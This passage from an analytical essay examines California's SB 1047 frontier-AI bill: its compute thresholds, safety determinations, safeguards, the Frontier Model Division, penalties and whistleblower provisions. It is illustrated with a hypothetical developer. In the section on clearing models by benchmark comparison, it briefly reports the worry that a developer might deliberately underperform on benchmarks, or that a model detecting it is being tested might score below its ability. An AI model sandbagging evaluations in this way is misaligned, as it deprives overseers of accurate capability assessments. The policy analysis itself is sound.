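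Much of this dispute depends on whether models at the 2024 standard are dangerous, which nobody knew in 2024. If they are, a cheap model at that level is as dangerous as an expensive one, and arguably more so because more people can make it. If they are harmless, the test would subject more and more harmless models to safety rules. The February bill partly addressed this by letting developers clear a new model in advance if it scored lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that had already been cleared. But somebody had to have cleared a better model first, and a small model that matched it on even one benchmark would not have qualified.

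The definition included no way to change the standard as evidence came in. The February text let the new Frontier Model Division issue guidance on developers' duties, but gave it no power to change which models were covered. With that power, the division could have raised the standard if a few years of testing had shown that models at the 2024 level were safe.

Wiener later dropped the performance test. By July 3, according to Foley, a covered model had to use more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million. Because a model had to meet both conditions, the stricter one set the effective threshold. If the price of computing halved, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations, and the effective threshold would double. This protected start-ups, but it would also have exempted a very capable model that cost $20 million to train. Mowshowitz called the bill "severely weakened" in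 *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024). Wiener made a similar choice the next year, when he narrowed SB 53 to exclude foundation models below its computing threshold.

The Foundation for American Innovation was still attacking the original February definition in late May, more than two months after Wiener had begun to rewrite it. The foundation advised striking the "vague and discretionary language".

### Derivative models

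Many start-ups build products by fine-tuning a model that a larger company has released. The finished model's abilities depend on all the computation the original developer used, so a rule that simply counted the total computation behind a model might treat a start-up with ten employees as the developer of a covered model.

Wiener dealt with this through the idea of a derivative model, which the February text defined as a model derived from another one, including a modified or unmodified copy and a combination of a model with other software. The definition excluded any model "entirely independently trained". The main duties, including the safety determination before training and the annual certification, applied only to covered models that were not derivative. The bill also excluded an "application developer using sourced models" from its definition of a developer, but did not explain the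 phrase.

The bill exempted derivative models from its main duties but not from every provision, although POLITICO's analysis described them as exempt. Wiener did not exclude them from the definition of a covered model, and one provision refers to "the nonderivative version of the covered model", which implies that a covered model can have derivative versions. The bill's general duties for covered models, such as reporting safety incidents and publishing prices, could therefore have applied to a company that had only fine-tuned someone else's model, depending on whether it counted as an application developer.

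The exemption was also too wide because it set no limit on how much a developer could change the original model. Suppose a developer copied the weights of a small free model, enlarged it, and trained it with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold. The result would still be a modified copy of another model and not "entirely" independently trained, so on a literal reading the main duties would not apply to it. They would not apply to the small original either, because that model was never covered. A court might have rejected this reading, but the April 16 text still had the same definition.

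Opponents worried more about the original developer, who had to guard against harm from derivatives. *Block SB 1047* gives the example of a model that writes emails, which a criminal combines with a link to malware. It argues that because a combination with other software counts as a derivative, the developer could be liable even though the model had only written an email. The example leaves out the bill's other limits. The harm had to be on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and it had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, a condition an ordinary email would rarely meet. But the definition of a derivative was broad enough to include the email program.

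Later versions set a compute threshold for fine-tuned models. The text of SB 1047 in the California Assembly's summer 2024 analysis covered a fine-tuned model in its own right once the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations, more than the estimate for all of GPT-4's training.

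## What a developer would have to do

Under the September framework in SB 294, a developer would have submitted its safety plans to the state, and a reviewing body would have judged them. In the February text of SB 1047, Wiener asked much more of developers, but he let them decide whether their own models passed a legal test of safety. A developer would certify the result to the state if its model passed and take on a long list of safeguards if it didn't. It wouldn't need government approval to train or release the model.

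When Senator Wiener's office announced the bill, it described the duties as "basic precautions" and said that the largest developers should take "reasonable care" to prevent serious harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and it depends on how a company behaves. The bill's test was harder to satisfy because it depended on what a company could rule out about its model, and a careful company may still not know what its model can do.

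### Hazardous capability

In the text that the California Legislature printed on February 7, a covered model had a "hazardous capability" if it could enable any of these harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
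- at least $500 million of damage by an AI model acting on its own, through conduct that would break the Penal Code if a person did it;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model. A model that only repeated what an attacker could find in a library would therefore not have a hazardous capability. Because the comparison was with having no covered model at all, a developer could not argue that its model added nothing if a rival's covered model could already help someone make a nerve agent. But an attacker without a covered model could still use models below the threshold. Once a small, free model offered the same help, a covered model that offered it would no longer have a hazardous capability, although the danger to the public would have grown.

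A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out. Without this rule, a developer could have trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and then truthfully reported that the model refused them.

The sponsors kept the list short on purpose. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reportedly had the largest input into the regulatory part of the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said the sponsors wanted to cover the biggest harms "in a politically reasonable way". They discussed election interference and a right for individuals to sue, but left both out.

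Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 objected to the $500 million figure. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, supported the bill. But it told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the figure was remarkably high and that developers would find it extremely hard to assess in early testing. It wanted Wiener to drop the figure and to count property damage, as well as casualties, from weapons of mass destruction. Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, made a similar point in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the week the bill was introduced. He asked whether people wouldn't be quite concerned about a model that did $50 million of damage on its own.

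They were right that the figure is hard to test against. A developer can find out whether its model spots a flaw in the software that runs a power station, but not what an attack through that flaw would cost, because that depends on how well the operator has protected the station and how quickly it can make repairs. For weapons, the February text gives no number and does not define "mass casualties".

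### The positive safety determination

A developer made a positive safety determination when it concluded that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a covered model had a hazardous capability or "may come close" to having one. It had to allow a reasonable margin for safety and account for changes people might make after training, such as fine-tuning the model, giving it tools or removing its safeguards.

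Readers tended to restate this standard as easier or harder to meet than it was. Foley described it as a "reasonable belief" that a model has no hazardous capability. But a company that puts the chance that its model could help someone make a biological weapon at one in twenty may reasonably believe that the model can't, and it has hardly excluded the possibility. Ball overstated the standard in an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024). He wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability. The word "reasonably" sets a lower bar than a guarantee, and a company that could not make the determination was still allowed to train its model.

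The phrase "may come close" made the standard stricter again. It guards against a known weakness of testing, that a model can fail a test in June and pass it in August because somebody has found a better way to prompt it. Anthropic's sixfold safety margin had the same purpose, but SB 1047 did not specify a number or a unit as Anthropic had. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a sixfold margin would mean showing that the danger begins only beyond 1.8 × 10^27 operations.

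It is also unclear what a model had to come close to. The phrase could refer to the size of the harm, so that a model that could enable $450 million of damage would fail. Or it could refer to how much the model helps, so that a model would fail if it took an attacker through most of the steps but not the last. The drafters probably meant the amount of help, since tests measure that.

On Wiener's evidence, few general-purpose models above the threshold would have passed before training. He told the committee that existing models already showed "warning signs". If so, a larger model arguably came close to having a hazardous capability. He also wrote that, without testing, it was "impossible to rule out the chance" that the next generation would have such capabilities. Developers cannot test a model before training it, so by his account none could have ruled out those capabilities in advance.

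### Covered guidance

In making the determination, a developer had to "incorporate all covered guidance", a term for outside advice from several kinds of source:

- applicable guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and from the Frontier Model Division;
- industry best practices, including the relevant safety practices of developers of comparable models, and standards that experts in academia or nonprofits commonly or generally recognise;
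- applicable safety-enhancing standards from standards organisations.

A developer that could not make the determination had to "implement" all of it.

Ball objected to the word "all" and asked sarcastically whether these sources would never contradict one another. Mowshowitz replied that the law does not work that way, because only "applicable" standards count and California would decide which ones were applicable. His reply deals with NIST and the standards organisations, but not with best practices. The drafters did not limit those to "applicable" ones or give anyone the job of deciding which ones counted.

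Best practices were the most demanding part of the definition. Read literally, the definition could bind a company to a safety practice because a competitor had adopted it. Anthropic had promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and a rival with a comparable model might have had to do the same. This could have spread good practices quickly, but every developer would have had to track the others' practices, some of which were secret.

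The industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that nobody could yet say what would qualify as a best practice. It wanted the state to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had finished its work on standards. Wiener answered that the definition was deliberately open-ended because the field was changing and it was not yet possible to name every guideline or every organisation that would issue one. The committee accepted his goal but called the language "arguably overly vague" and noted how often the drafters relied on the word "reasonable". It was reading the March 20 version, which defined covered guidance the same way as the February version.

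### Larkspur decides whether to train

Suppose SB 1047 had become law in its February form, and an invented company called Larkspur planned to train a general-purpose language model using 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. At the price Wiener's office gave, the training run would cost about $300 million.

Before it starts training, Larkspur must decide whether it can make a positive safety determination. Its later duties depend on that decision and on the results of its tests on the trained model. In the table, a "cleared" model is one for which the developer has made a positive safety determination.

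| Stage | Cleared before training | Cleared by tests after training | Never cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Certify the basis for the determination, under penalty of perjury | Put safeguards in place | Put safeguards in place |
| After training | No tests required | Test, then certify the methods and results | Test |
| On release | No special conditions | No special conditions | Prevent critical harms, and hold the model back if the risk is unreasonable |
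| Every year | No certification | No certification once cleared | Certification by a senior officer |
| After a safety incident | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |

As a shortcut, Larkspur may clear its model in advance if the model will score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than another model that a developer has already cleared, or than a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". So if no leading developer has cleared its model, the companies behind them can't use the shortcut either. Mowshowitz read the rule more broadly, taking it to mean that any model behind the frontier would pass automatically, and that a company would be safe as soon as someone else had a substantially better model.

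Mowshowitz also saw ways the shortcut could be abused or fail. A developer might deliberately make its model do badly on the benchmarks, or an earlier developer might have inflated its scores, making an honest competitor look weaker than it was. A model that could detect that it was being tested might score below its ability. The prediction could be wrong, or the benchmarks might measure the wrong things. By April 8, Wiener had added a condition that the new model must not have "greater general capability" than the one it was compared with, according to the California Legislature's version of the bill from that day. The condition helps against doctored scores, but a developer would still have had to predict general capability before training.

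Larkspur's model will be larger than any a competitor has cleared, so Larkspur must use the main test instead. Ball conceded that developers can forecast benchmark scores fairly well, but pointed out that models often develop specific abilities unexpectedly during training. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose funders included Amazon and Apple, complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would have to certify a model's safety before they began testing it. The Chamber of Commerce coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer had to make the determination before training a model but could not make it without training the model.

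Larkspur has to determine whether it can make a positive safety determination, and it can lawfully conclude that it can't, so the bill's text does not create the catch-22. The committee made this point in its reply to the coalition and added that most developers would probably be unable to make a positive determination before training. Mowshowitz had read the bill the same way in February and called the determination an escape clause.

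So the step was useful mainly as an exemption for models that were large but plainly harmless. The developer of a very large weather model, for example, could honestly rule out that it would help anyone build a bomb. The February wording made it sound as though every developer was supposed to pass. Wiener later renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", which describes it better.

### The safeguards

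Larkspur concludes that it can't clear its model, so it must put the bill's safeguards in place before training begins. Mowshowitz wrote that a developer who could not show safety in advance only had to wait until after training, and that precautions applied if it failed again. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball quoted the words "before initiating training" and called him "unambiguously wrong". Ball was right about the timing, but his description of a regulatory process lasting months or even years is misleading, because Larkspur needs no permit and faces no waiting period. It has to send a copy of its safety plan to the Frontier Model Division, and can then begin training.

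Larkspur's cybersecurity must be good enough to prevent theft, misuse or escape of the model's weights. In SB 294, Wiener had wanted unqualified protection from foreign states, which no company could have provided. The February text requires protections "appropriate in light of the risks", including the risk from foreign states, and a company can meet that standard.

Larkspur must also be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". This includes rented computers. Mowshowitz thought the definition too narrow to be useful, since in a real emergency the copies that matter may be on other people's machines. Open-source developers feared that it was too broad. The definition is unclear because it doesn't say who "a person" is. If it means the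 developer, Larkspur has to control only its own copies, but if it means anyone, Larkspur has to be able to switch off a model on a stranger's laptop. The drafters almost certainly meant the developer, but the April 8 version still had the same wording.

The longest requirement was a written safety and security protocol. It had to give reasonable assurance of one of two things. Either Larkspur would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or enable anyone else to derive one, or its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms if the model had such a capability. A company could therefore knowingly build a dangerous model if it had good reason to think it could contain the danger. The protocol had to include:

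- specific tests, and the results that would be sufficient to clear the model;
- an explanation of how the tests allowed for a safety margin and for modifications by outside experts;
- enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests;
- the conditions that would require a full shutdown;
- the procedure for changing the protocol.

Larkspur had to put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol, review it every year and send the state any changes within ten business days. The bill did not specify when a company must shut a model down, but it required the company to follow its own protocol. If Larkspur wrote that it would stop after a certain test result, it had to stop. A company could make this commitment as weak as it liked, provided the whole protocol still gave reasonable assurance.

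Law firms and supporters disagreed on how much outside checking this involved. DLA Piper listed "third-party model testing" among the main requirements in *California's SB-1047* (2024). The bill did require tests to take account of what outside experts could get the model to do, and third parties had to be able to repeat the tests, but nobody outside Larkspur had to repeat them. Audits could be internal. The Future of Life Institute objected that large companies should not be "grading their own homework" and asked for compulsory independent audits. The committee also suggested them.

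A protocol detailed enough for outsiders to repeat would be sensitive, because instructions for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen partly explain how to get that help. The February text has no clause keeping the protocol confidential once the state has a copy.

Finally, Larkspur may not start training if there remains an "unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. SB 294 had no such obligation to stop. This requirement is hard to apply before training for the same reason as the safety determination, but it is less strict, because Larkspur only has to reduce the danger to a level that a court would consider reasonable, rather than exclude it.

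### Testing after training

When training ends, Larkspur must test the model under its protocol and try again to clear it by the same standard as before. Larkspur might bring in biologists to see whether the model helps them plan an experiment they couldn't plan without it, or have security engineers fine-tune it on examples of cyberattacks.

If the results are reassuring, Larkspur clears the model and most of its duties end. It must send the state a certification with the basis for the decision, the test methods and the results. The certification is due within 90 days and no later than 30 days after the model goes into commercial, public or widespread use. The drafters did not specify when the 90 days begin, but they presumably run from the date Larkspur clears the model. If Larkspur clears its model on July 1 and releases it on July 10, it has until August 9, so the public could use the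 model for a month before the state learns why Larkspur considered it safe.

Test results are often ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. The bill required a developer to rule out hazardous capabilities before clearing a model, so an ambiguous result would have left the safeguards in force. This cautious rule would have given companies a permanent reason to invest in better tests, but it would also have left many harmless models uncleared.

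### Releasing a model that did not pass

Larkspur's results are inconclusive, so its model has still not been cleared. Larkspur may still release the model if it takes reasonable measures to prevent people from using the hazardous capabilities, or a derivative model, to cause a critical harm. As far as reasonably possible, it must be able to trace the model's actions and any resulting harm to the model and to the responsible user. It must also impose reasonable requirements on companies that build derivative models. It must not release the model if an unreasonable risk remains.

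Mowshowitz was surprised that a developer could still release the model ("you can still deploy it at all?!") and worried that the drafters had not taken the scenario seriously. In his view, a developer reaches this point only with a model that breaks new ground and that it could not show to be safe. His concern is strongest where tests have found a hazardous capability. Where tests were merely inconclusive, a ban would have stopped most new frontier models because of uncertainty alone. The February text is weak here because it sets the same conditions in both cases and relies only on the vague words "unreasonable risk" to separate a model that might be dangerous from one that is.

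The drafting also left a gap between the conditions for training and those for release. Before training, Larkspur had to consider whether "an individual, or the covered model itself" might cause a critical harm, but the conditions on release mentioned only an individual. A literal reader could conclude that a developer had to consider the danger of a model committing crimes on its own, one of the four harms in the bill, when deciding whether to train it but not when deciding whether to release it. Nothing in the debate suggests that Wiener intended this, but the gap was still there on April 8.

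### What open release would require

If Larkspur has cleared the model, no special condition applies to publishing its weights for anyone to download. The determination already had to account for people fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards, so publishing the weights should not create a danger that Larkspur has not considered.

Open release of an uncleared model is close to impossible. Larkspur cannot prevent misuse by someone who has a private copy and has stripped out the safeguards, and a criminal will ignore any conditions in the licence. Larkspur has to trace harm to a user only as far as reasonably possible, but with a downloaded model very little tracing may be possible.

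Ball first wrote that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Mowshowitz replied that it banned no open models that already existed, and that derivative models, which include most open ones, were exempt by default. Ball conceded that he should have written "foundation models" but stood by his argument, saying that the freedom to modify a foundation model is worth little if nobody can lawfully publish one.

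Ball's prediction would have come true for the largest models if developers could seldom clear them. The committee thought developers would probably seldom be able to do so before training, and the words "may come close" made it harder to clear a model after training. Mowshowitz thought that critics who called this a ban on open source were in effect admitting that open models could not be made safe. That does not follow, because poor tests may leave a developer unable to prove that a harmless model is harmless. The disagreement is about who should bear the burden of that uncertainty. Wiener put it on the developer, which makes sense for weapons capable of mass casualties, since nobody can recall published weights if the developer was wrong.

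### Perjury and honest mistakes

A developer that cleared its model before training had to certify the basis for its conclusion "under penalty of perjury", which is usually the crime of lying in a sworn statement. Ball warned that anyone who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, with up to four years in jail. Chamber of Progress argued that a company could be charged with perjury for failing to imagine everything users might do with its model.

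This overstates the danger, as Ball half admitted in his rebuttal when he asked how an uncertain claim about the future could be "knowingly false". The officer certifies that the developer can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, and why. An officer who sets out the evidence honestly has told the truth even if the model later proves dangerous. A careless signatory still ran some risk, because section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement one knows to be false. Lawyers would have told officers to certify their evidence in detail and avoid flat assurances, which would have made the certificates more useful to the state.

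In the February text, the threat of perjury covered less than critics supposed. It appeared only in the clause on clearing a model before training, a step most developers were expected to fail, and not in the clauses on certification after testing or annual certification. The text gave the rank of the person who had to sign the annual certificate, but did not specify who had to sign the one that carried the threat of perjury. The committee suggested making the two clearance procedures consistent. In August 2024, Wiener removed the perjury penalty from the bill.

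The February text dealt with honest mistakes only indirectly. Relying on an "unreasonable" determination did not relieve a developer of its duties, which implies that relying on a reasonable one did, even if it was wrong. A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored a foreseeable risk, or a foreseeable weakness in its testing, and this led to an inaccurate result. A risk was foreseeable if any of these had identified it by the time of release: the state, the federal AI Safety Institute, an organisation that either of them cited, or any other developer of a comparable model.

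This definition is harsh in two ways. Larkspur might clear a model in January based on everything then known, and a rival might discover a new danger in April. If Larkspur released the model in June without considering that danger, its January decision would count as unreasonable. The text also did not require the rival to have told anyone, so Larkspur could be held to have foreseen a risk that only another company knew about.

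The February text also lacked guidance on what a developer should do after discovering a reasonable mistake. The March 20 version added a clause under which a developer that made a "good faith error" would be deemed to have complied if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. This was an improvement, but the 30 days ran from the end of training, not from the discovery. A company that found its mistake on the 31st day, or six months into commercial use, was not covered. Later discovery is more likely because many more people are probing the model by then.

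### Annual certification and incident reports

As long as its model remains uncleared, Larkspur must certify every year that it has complied with the bill. The chief technology officer or someone more senior must sign the certification. It must describe the hazardous capabilities the model has or may reasonably have, the test results, and the risk that following the protocol will not be enough to prevent harm.

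The officer would have had to write down how the company's safeguards might fail, even though the bill allowed the model to stay in use only if the risk wasn't unreasonable. A candid account would have been useful to the state and to anyone who later sued the company, so lawyers would have pushed for a bland one. Requiring one named person to sign would have countered that pressure somewhat, since few executives want to have signed a document that left out a danger that later materialised.

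Incident reports applied to all covered models. Larkspur had to tell the state as quickly as possible, and no later than 72 hours after it learned of an incident or of facts that gave it reason to believe one had happened. (He's summary for POLITICO gives four days.) An incident could be:

- a model engaging on its own in a sustained sequence of unsafe behaviour that no user had requested;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorised access to, or escape of the model's weights;
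- a critical failure of the controls that limit access to a hazardous capability;
- unauthorised use of a hazardous capability.

If a contractor copied the weights to a private drive and Larkspur's security team noticed at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the company would have to report it by 9 a.m. on Thursday, whether or not anyone had used the copy. The $500 million thresholds don't apply to these reports, so developers would have to report near misses as well as disasters.

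Mowshowitz found it odd that a model's unsafe behaviour counted as an incident only if no user had asked for it, since developers are supposed to stop models from obeying such requests. The drafters probably wanted to separate a model acting by itself from a person misusing it. But misuse that falls short of a hazardous capability then fits no category of incident, unless "malicious use" refers to the model and not just its weights. On that broader reading, which He's summary adopts, every fraudulent email written with the model would be an incident. The February text also required developers to report the theft of a cleared model, even though such a model by definition posed no great danger. By April 8, Wiener had limited the theft and control-failure provisions to uncleared models.

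### Disclosure alone

Wiener could have kept to the approach of SB 294 and required companies to disclose their plans, tests and incidents without having to meet a legal standard of safety. Ball, the bill's most prominent early critic, mentioned in his rebuttal a forthcoming article in which he argued for similar reporting requirements for frontier models. The Biden executive order also relied on reports to the federal government. The judiciary committee called SB 1047's duties "generally aligned" with the order, but a developer could comply with the order by reporting a worrying test result, while under SB 1047 the same result would have restricted what it could do with the model.

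Disclosure avoids most of the difficulties in the February text. Nobody has to decide what "come close" means, and a company with ambiguous results can report that they are ambiguous. Over time, legislators would learn from the reports which tests work. But disclosure sets no minimum standard, so a company that planned to do almost nothing about a dangerous capability could comply by describing its plan accurately.

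A middle option was to require testing after training and before release, with security in the meantime, but no determination before training. Developers already did much of this. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their systems before release and protect unreleased weights. Sam Altman told the United States Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. The committee cited these commitments as evidence that SB 1047 required little that was new. They support the testing and security rules, but none of the commitments the committee quoted involved ruling out a danger before training.

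In 2025 Wiener returned to disclosure with SB 53, which he rebuilt around the report of the governor's working group. Newsom signed it that September. The supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* had described the earlier bill as "light-touch" from its earliest stages. The term better fits SB 53, which a California Assembly committee analysis called both "light-touch" and "much narrower than its predecessor".

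Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The February text had no casualty figure. SB 53 would not require Larkspur to make any determination before training or to build a shutdown capability, and it would not forbid Larkspur to release a model with an unreasonable risk.

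SB 53 is stricter than the SB 294 framework in that a company has to do what its published plan promises, but weaker in that it does not require the outside audits SB 294 allowed for. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), legislators wrote that they wanted more transparency. They also wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law.

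## Who would enforce the bill and with what penalties

SB 294 had called for an unnamed reviewing body that could audit laboratories, and for liability for those that failed to take appropriate precautions. Under Wiener's February text, a new Frontier Model Division would collect developers' paperwork and write guidance, and the state's attorney general would take offenders to court. Neither office could audit developers, although auditing was the only specific power SB 294 had given its reviewing body.

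### The Frontier Model Division

Wiener placed the Division in the California Department of Technology. The department's director is the state's chief information officer, whose duties, as listed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, concern the state government's own computer systems. Supervising private companies would have been new work for the department. By June 2024, according to a California Assembly analysis, Wiener had moved the Division to the department's parent, the Government Operations Agency. He removed it from the bill in August, according to Kris Yotam's wiki.

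The text that the California Legislature printed on February 7 gives the Division a long list of tasks. The main ones were to:

- review the annual certifications from developers of uncleared models and publish a summary of its findings;
- publish incident reports in anonymous form;
- advise the attorney general on possible violations;
- issue guidance and standards, and accredit outside firms to certify that developers followed them;
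- run confidential meetings where developers could share ways of managing risk;
- appoint a committee to advise the governor on when an AI event justified declaring a state of emergency.

The Division would have had to review only the annual certifications. A developer that cleared a model, exempting it from most of the bill's duties, would also have had to send the Division a certificate explaining why, but the bill would not have required anyone to read it. The Division's staff could still have read it and told the attorney general about any doubts. They could not have inspected the laboratory, repeated a test, demanded further documents from the developer, stopped a training run or imposed a fine.

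The Future of Life Institute, which had called for independent audits, would have accepted audits by the Division itself. The judiciary committee suggested strengthening both the Division and the attorney general, but Wiener chose outside auditors. A later version of the bill gave the attorney general access to the full audit report on request and required developers to send the attorney general their compliance statements. It also exempted the audit report and the safety protocol from public records requests, which closed the confidentiality gap in the February text.

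Two of the Division's tasks conflicted. Developers would have been less frank in its confidential meetings if they knew that the same office advised the attorney general on whom to sue. The February text has no provision keeping what they said there out of a lawsuit.

The Division could have charged developers fees, including one for submitting a certification, up to the reasonable cost of running the Division. Because the bill would have covered so few companies, the fees could have been substantial. If five developers had equally split a cost of $5 million a year, each would have paid $1 million. The Division could have spent the money only after the Legislature appropriated it, so a tight budget could have left it without staff while the developers' duties stayed in force.

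### Whether this amounted to licensing

In *New state agency would be required to certify AI models*, the trade group Chamber of Progress made an early attack on this arrangement, describing the Division as an office that would "certify AI models before they can be trained". The group seems to have thought of the arrangement as a licence, since the address of a Chamber page that He linked to in his POLITICO analysis includes the words "requires AI licensing".

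Developers would have certified their own models, so the Division would have had no applications to examine or turn down, as a licensing agency does. A developer that couldn't clear its model could still have started training once it had safeguards in place and had sent the Division its safety protocol. The Chamber was wrong on this point. The February digest may have contributed to the misunderstanding by saying the bill would "require" developers to decide whether they could make a positive safety determination. By April 16, the digest in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used "authorize" instead.

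The charge has more merit when it comes to guidance, which gave the Division considerable power over the industry for an office that otherwise only received forms. The developer of an uncleared model had to implement all covered guidance, including the Division's own, which could set "more specific requirements" for developers. The safety protocol also had to meet any further criteria the Division announced. So the Division could not refuse a particular company, but it could have set conditions that no company could meet, and the attorney general could then have sued anyone who trained a model regardless.

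Developers would also have lacked the main benefit of a licence, which is the certainty that they may go ahead. Under SB 1047, a company could spend $300 million on a model and find out years later that a judge thought it had left an "unreasonable risk". Lengerich, a critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, made a similar complaint about the perjury clause, asking how anyone could show that their view of a future risk would match that of "an unknown judge and jury in 10 years".

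Chamber of Progress also argued that the bill gave new companies a reason "not to outperform old models", because a developer could more easily clear a model that would score below one already cleared. This incentive existed but was probably weak, since a laboratory that spends $100 million on a model usually wants the best one on the market.

### What the attorney general could ask a court to do

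Under the February text, the attorney general, California's elected chief law officer, "shall" sue if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that a person was violating the new law. Read literally, this would have obliged him to sue a company for reporting an incident one day late. Prosecutors normally choose their cases, and the judiciary committee described the March 20 version as only authorising a suit.

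The duty to sue applied to every rule in the new chapter, including those on cloud companies and prices. It did not cover public bodies. The drafters defined a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so a state university that trained a covered model would probably have been exempt.

The bill's February text required severe harm or an imminent threat to public safety for only some of the orders a court could make. Senator Wiener's office suggested when it announced the bill that nothing would happen to a company until one of those conditions was met. It said the attorney general could hold a developer accountable if the developer caused severe harm "by behaving irresponsibly" or if its negligence posed an imminent threat to public safety.

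| What a court could award | February text | March 20 version |
|---|---|---|
| An injunction, a restraining order, or deletion of the model and its weights | Only after harm, or with an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Same condition |
| Full shutdown of a model | No such condition | Same condition as deletion |
| Damages for people the violation had hurt | No such condition | Same condition as deletion |
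| Civil penalty | No such condition | No such condition |

It makes sense that penalties did not depend on harm, because most of the bill's duties apply before anything has gone wrong. Requiring a safety protocol would have little effect if the state could fine a company for not having one only after a disaster.

Shutdown is different because it can end a company's whole business. On a literal reading of the February text, a judge could have shut down a model because its developer had not published a price list, even if the model endangered nobody. A judge would hardly have found that "appropriate", as the text required, but the text still made a temporary restraining order harder to get than a shutdown. The drafters can't have intended that, and by March 20 Wiener had put shutdown under the same condition as deletion.

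The condition was also loosely worded. It used "harm" rather than the bill's defined term "critical harm", so a court might have accepted damage well below $500 million. It is less clear how the attorney general would have proved an imminent threat. The best evidence would often have been the developer's own annual certification, which had to assess the risk that its safeguards might fail.

An order to delete a model would have been the bill's most severe remedy, because it would have destroyed what the developer had paid for. But it could have bound only the person responsible for the violation. If thieves had taken the weights or the developer had published them, other people's copies would still have existed.

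### What a violation would cost

A court could impose a civil penalty, which is a fine that does not involve a criminal conviction. The February text sets the maximum at 10 percent of the cost of developing the covered model, "excluding labor cost", for a first violation, and 30 percent for each later one. If a developer spent $200 million on a model, including $50 million on labor, the penalty would be based on the remaining $150 million. The developer could owe up to $15 million for the first violation and up to $45 million for each later one, so four violations could cost it the full $150 million.

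The text doesn't specify how to count violations. A company that operates for 100 days without the ability to shut its model down might have committed one violation or a hundred. It is also unclear whether the count restarts with each new model. The count matters because the penalty triples after the first violation.

Setting the penalty as a percentage of the model's cost lets it rise as models become more expensive, whereas a fixed sum that hurts a company in 2024 may be trivial once models cost ten times as much. The penalty also grows, at least roughly, with the developer's resources. Leaving out labour may have been meant to avoid penalising companies for hiring more people, including safety staff, though Wiener's office did not explain the choice.

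The penalty formula works badly in several situations. A company caught breaking the rules just before a training run has spent little on the model, so 10 percent of the cost so far may be very small. Cloud companies also had duties under the bill, and the Legislative Counsel's digest said the attorney general could recover a penalty from them, but they might not have developed any model from which to calculate one.

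The similar-performance test could also lead to low penalties for dangerous models. If a developer in 2030 could match the 2024 standard for $1.6 million, its first penalty could not exceed $160,000, even if the model was as dangerous as one that had cost $100 million.

A company deciding whether to comply would also consider its chances of getting caught. If it thought the attorney general had a one in five chance of discovering a violation and winning, a $15 million penalty would have an expected cost of $3 million, and the penalty alone would not justify a safeguard that cost more than that. Damages, bad publicity and the threat of a shutdown would add to the pressure. For most developers, I expect the court orders to matter more than the fines, since a month without its main product could cost a large company far more than $15 million.

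 SB 53 later set a flat maximum of $1 million per violation, which is lighter still.

Wiener also tried to stop companies from organising themselves to avoid paying. The law normally treats a company as separate from its owners, so a parent company does not owe its subsidiary's debts. A developer could therefore train its model in a subsidiary that rents its chips and owns only the model. The judiciary committee called such arrangements "corporate shell games".

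The February text required a court to ignore the legal separation between affiliated companies and hold them liable together if someone had shaped the corporate structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure would hinder collecting the penalty or enforcing an injunction. An ordinary subsidiary set up years earlier for tax reasons would not have met this test. The text also made defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties, so the state could collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave them to settle the shares among themselves.

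### Employees who report violations

Neither office could audit a developer, so the state would have relied heavily on employees to reveal that a company's paperwork was false. Under the February text, a developer could not stop an employee from giving the attorney general information, or retaliate against one who did, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the information showed a breach of the safety duties. Developers had to tell everyone working on covered models about these rights. The attorney general could publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if that served the public interest.

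Much of this repeated existing law. The drafters based the section on California's general whistleblower statute, which already protects employees who report suspected violations of state law to a government agency. An employee who suffered retaliation would have used that statute's procedures, which allow a court to intervene while the case is pending. The main additions were the notice and the power to publish.

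The protection had gaps:

- It covered employees but did not mention contractors, although the bill expected contractors to work on covered models.
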